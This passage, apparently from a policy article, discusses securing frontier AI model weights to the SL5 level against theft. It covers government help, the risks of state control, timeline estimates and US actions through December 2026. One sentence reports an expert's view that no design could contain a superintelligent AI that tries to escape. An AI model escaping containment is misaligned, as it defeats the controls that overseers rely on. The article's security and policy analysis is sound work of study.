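Government help also doesn't solve the problem of protecting a model that serves customers over the internet. Nevo told AI Frontiers that after decades of trial and error, engineers know that a device can use a cryptographic key 100 million times without revealing it. They have no comparable experience with AI models. Agencies could pay for the research but can't guarantee a result by a certain date.

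Thiergart also said that no design could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, though strong containment would give people time to find better solutions. Her point is about an AI that tries to escape, so it doesn't count against SL5 as a defence against foreign spies.

### The risks of state control

Ladish was "quite worried" about a government having exclusive control over one of the most powerful technologies ever made, because governments have often abused such power. He still saw no alternative to heavy government involvement and wanted strong checks on it. Harris and Harris also want safeguards, comparable to those for nuclear weapons, to prevent any one person or small group from controlling a superintelligent AI.

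Strict security rules carry risks even if the government never controls a model. Mitch and colleagues warn that such rules could shut out smaller companies, slow American labs while Chinese competitors face no similar rules, and encourage firms to do only what is required.

Companies may still need government help to reach SL5, but which kinds are worth accepting depends partly on how much power they give the government over a lab's model. Borrowing a red team or licensing a method against tampering gives it hardly any, while moving the lab's best model into a government-owned data centre gives it a great deal. A country could start with red teams and licensing and put off the data centres, although full-scale SL5 training would probably need sites like the ones Nevo proposed.

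### How dependence on government changes the estimates

Government help can shorten the work, but only after the government decides to give it. Suppose a lab would need seven years alone or three years with help, and does no work while it waits for the decision. If the decision comes after one year, the lab finishes in four years. If it comes after five, the lab finishes in eight, a year later than if it had gone ahead alone.

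The reason a lab needs government help determines how much waiting for it delays the lab. If companies can't do certain tasks, only those tasks have to wait, and the lab can start on its software and buildings. If companies are unwilling to pay, most of the work doesn't begin until the government acts, so the whole schedule moves back. If the only problem is testing, a lab could finish on time but not know how good its defences were.

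Most of the published estimates exclude the time before the government acts. Dean's 12 months begin once the government has made SL5 a top priority, and Nevo's two to three years begin when the White House launches the programme. Estimating when labs will reach SL5 therefore also requires a political forecast of when the government will act.

One of the few estimates for SL4 has a similar condition. An expert who often works with frontier labs told Harris and Harris that SL4 would take at least 1.5 to 2 years and a "massive investment". Counting from the publication of their report in April 2025, a lab would reach SL4 between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. In early December 2026, two people familiar with the matter still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the labs may not have made the investment.

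The same expert thought that going from SL4 to SL5 would almost certainly require entirely new data centres. Harris and Harris say that building one can take well over a year. A lab that finished SL4 before starting construction would therefore need at least two and a half to three years to reach both levels. Starting construction while still working on SL4 would shorten this. The estimate is based on one anonymous person's judgement and allows no time for a political decision.

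Harris and Harris think Congress would probably provide enough money for a national project only after AI had shown abilities as alarming as those of a weapon of mass destruction. They fear that would be too late to build the project securely. The government would have to upgrade existing sites in a hurry, but they doubt that anyone can bring an existing data centre up to SL5.

### What the US government had done by December 2026

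The federal government had taken several steps related to weight security, but all of them left decisions about it to the labs. Mitch and colleagues note that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre where companies and agencies can exchange information about threats to AI, and for more intelligence collection on AI risks. Both proposals address gaps in what companies can find out for themselves.

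President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June 2026. One of its aims is to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Cooperation is voluntary. The order also lets the government examine powerful models before their release. The dispute over that provision is an example of how a political decision can be narrowed while companies wait for it.

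An earlier draft gave the government 90 days for each review. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger the country's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. The delay lasted less than two weeks. After objections from industry, the final order cut the review period to 30 days, according to PPC Land. An SL5 programme would cost companies far more than a 90-day review, so it would probably face at least as much resistance.

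In early August, White House officials discussed a voluntary testing framework based on the order with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) lists requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders. If these apply to the government's testers, they protect a model only while it is being tested. If they also apply to the labs, they could improve security at the labs that take part.

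The national security memorandum of June 2026 came closest to what Nevo and Ladish had asked for. It called for voluntary partnerships, which could help with both the tasks that companies can't do and the tests they can't run. These partnerships correspond to voluntary cooperation in the RAND comparison. Mitch and colleagues rated that approach lowest of the four for security because it improves only particular areas, and only at firms that work with the government. Labs that already want SL5 may now find it easier to get help with vetting and testing, but those that think it is too expensive have no new reason to start.
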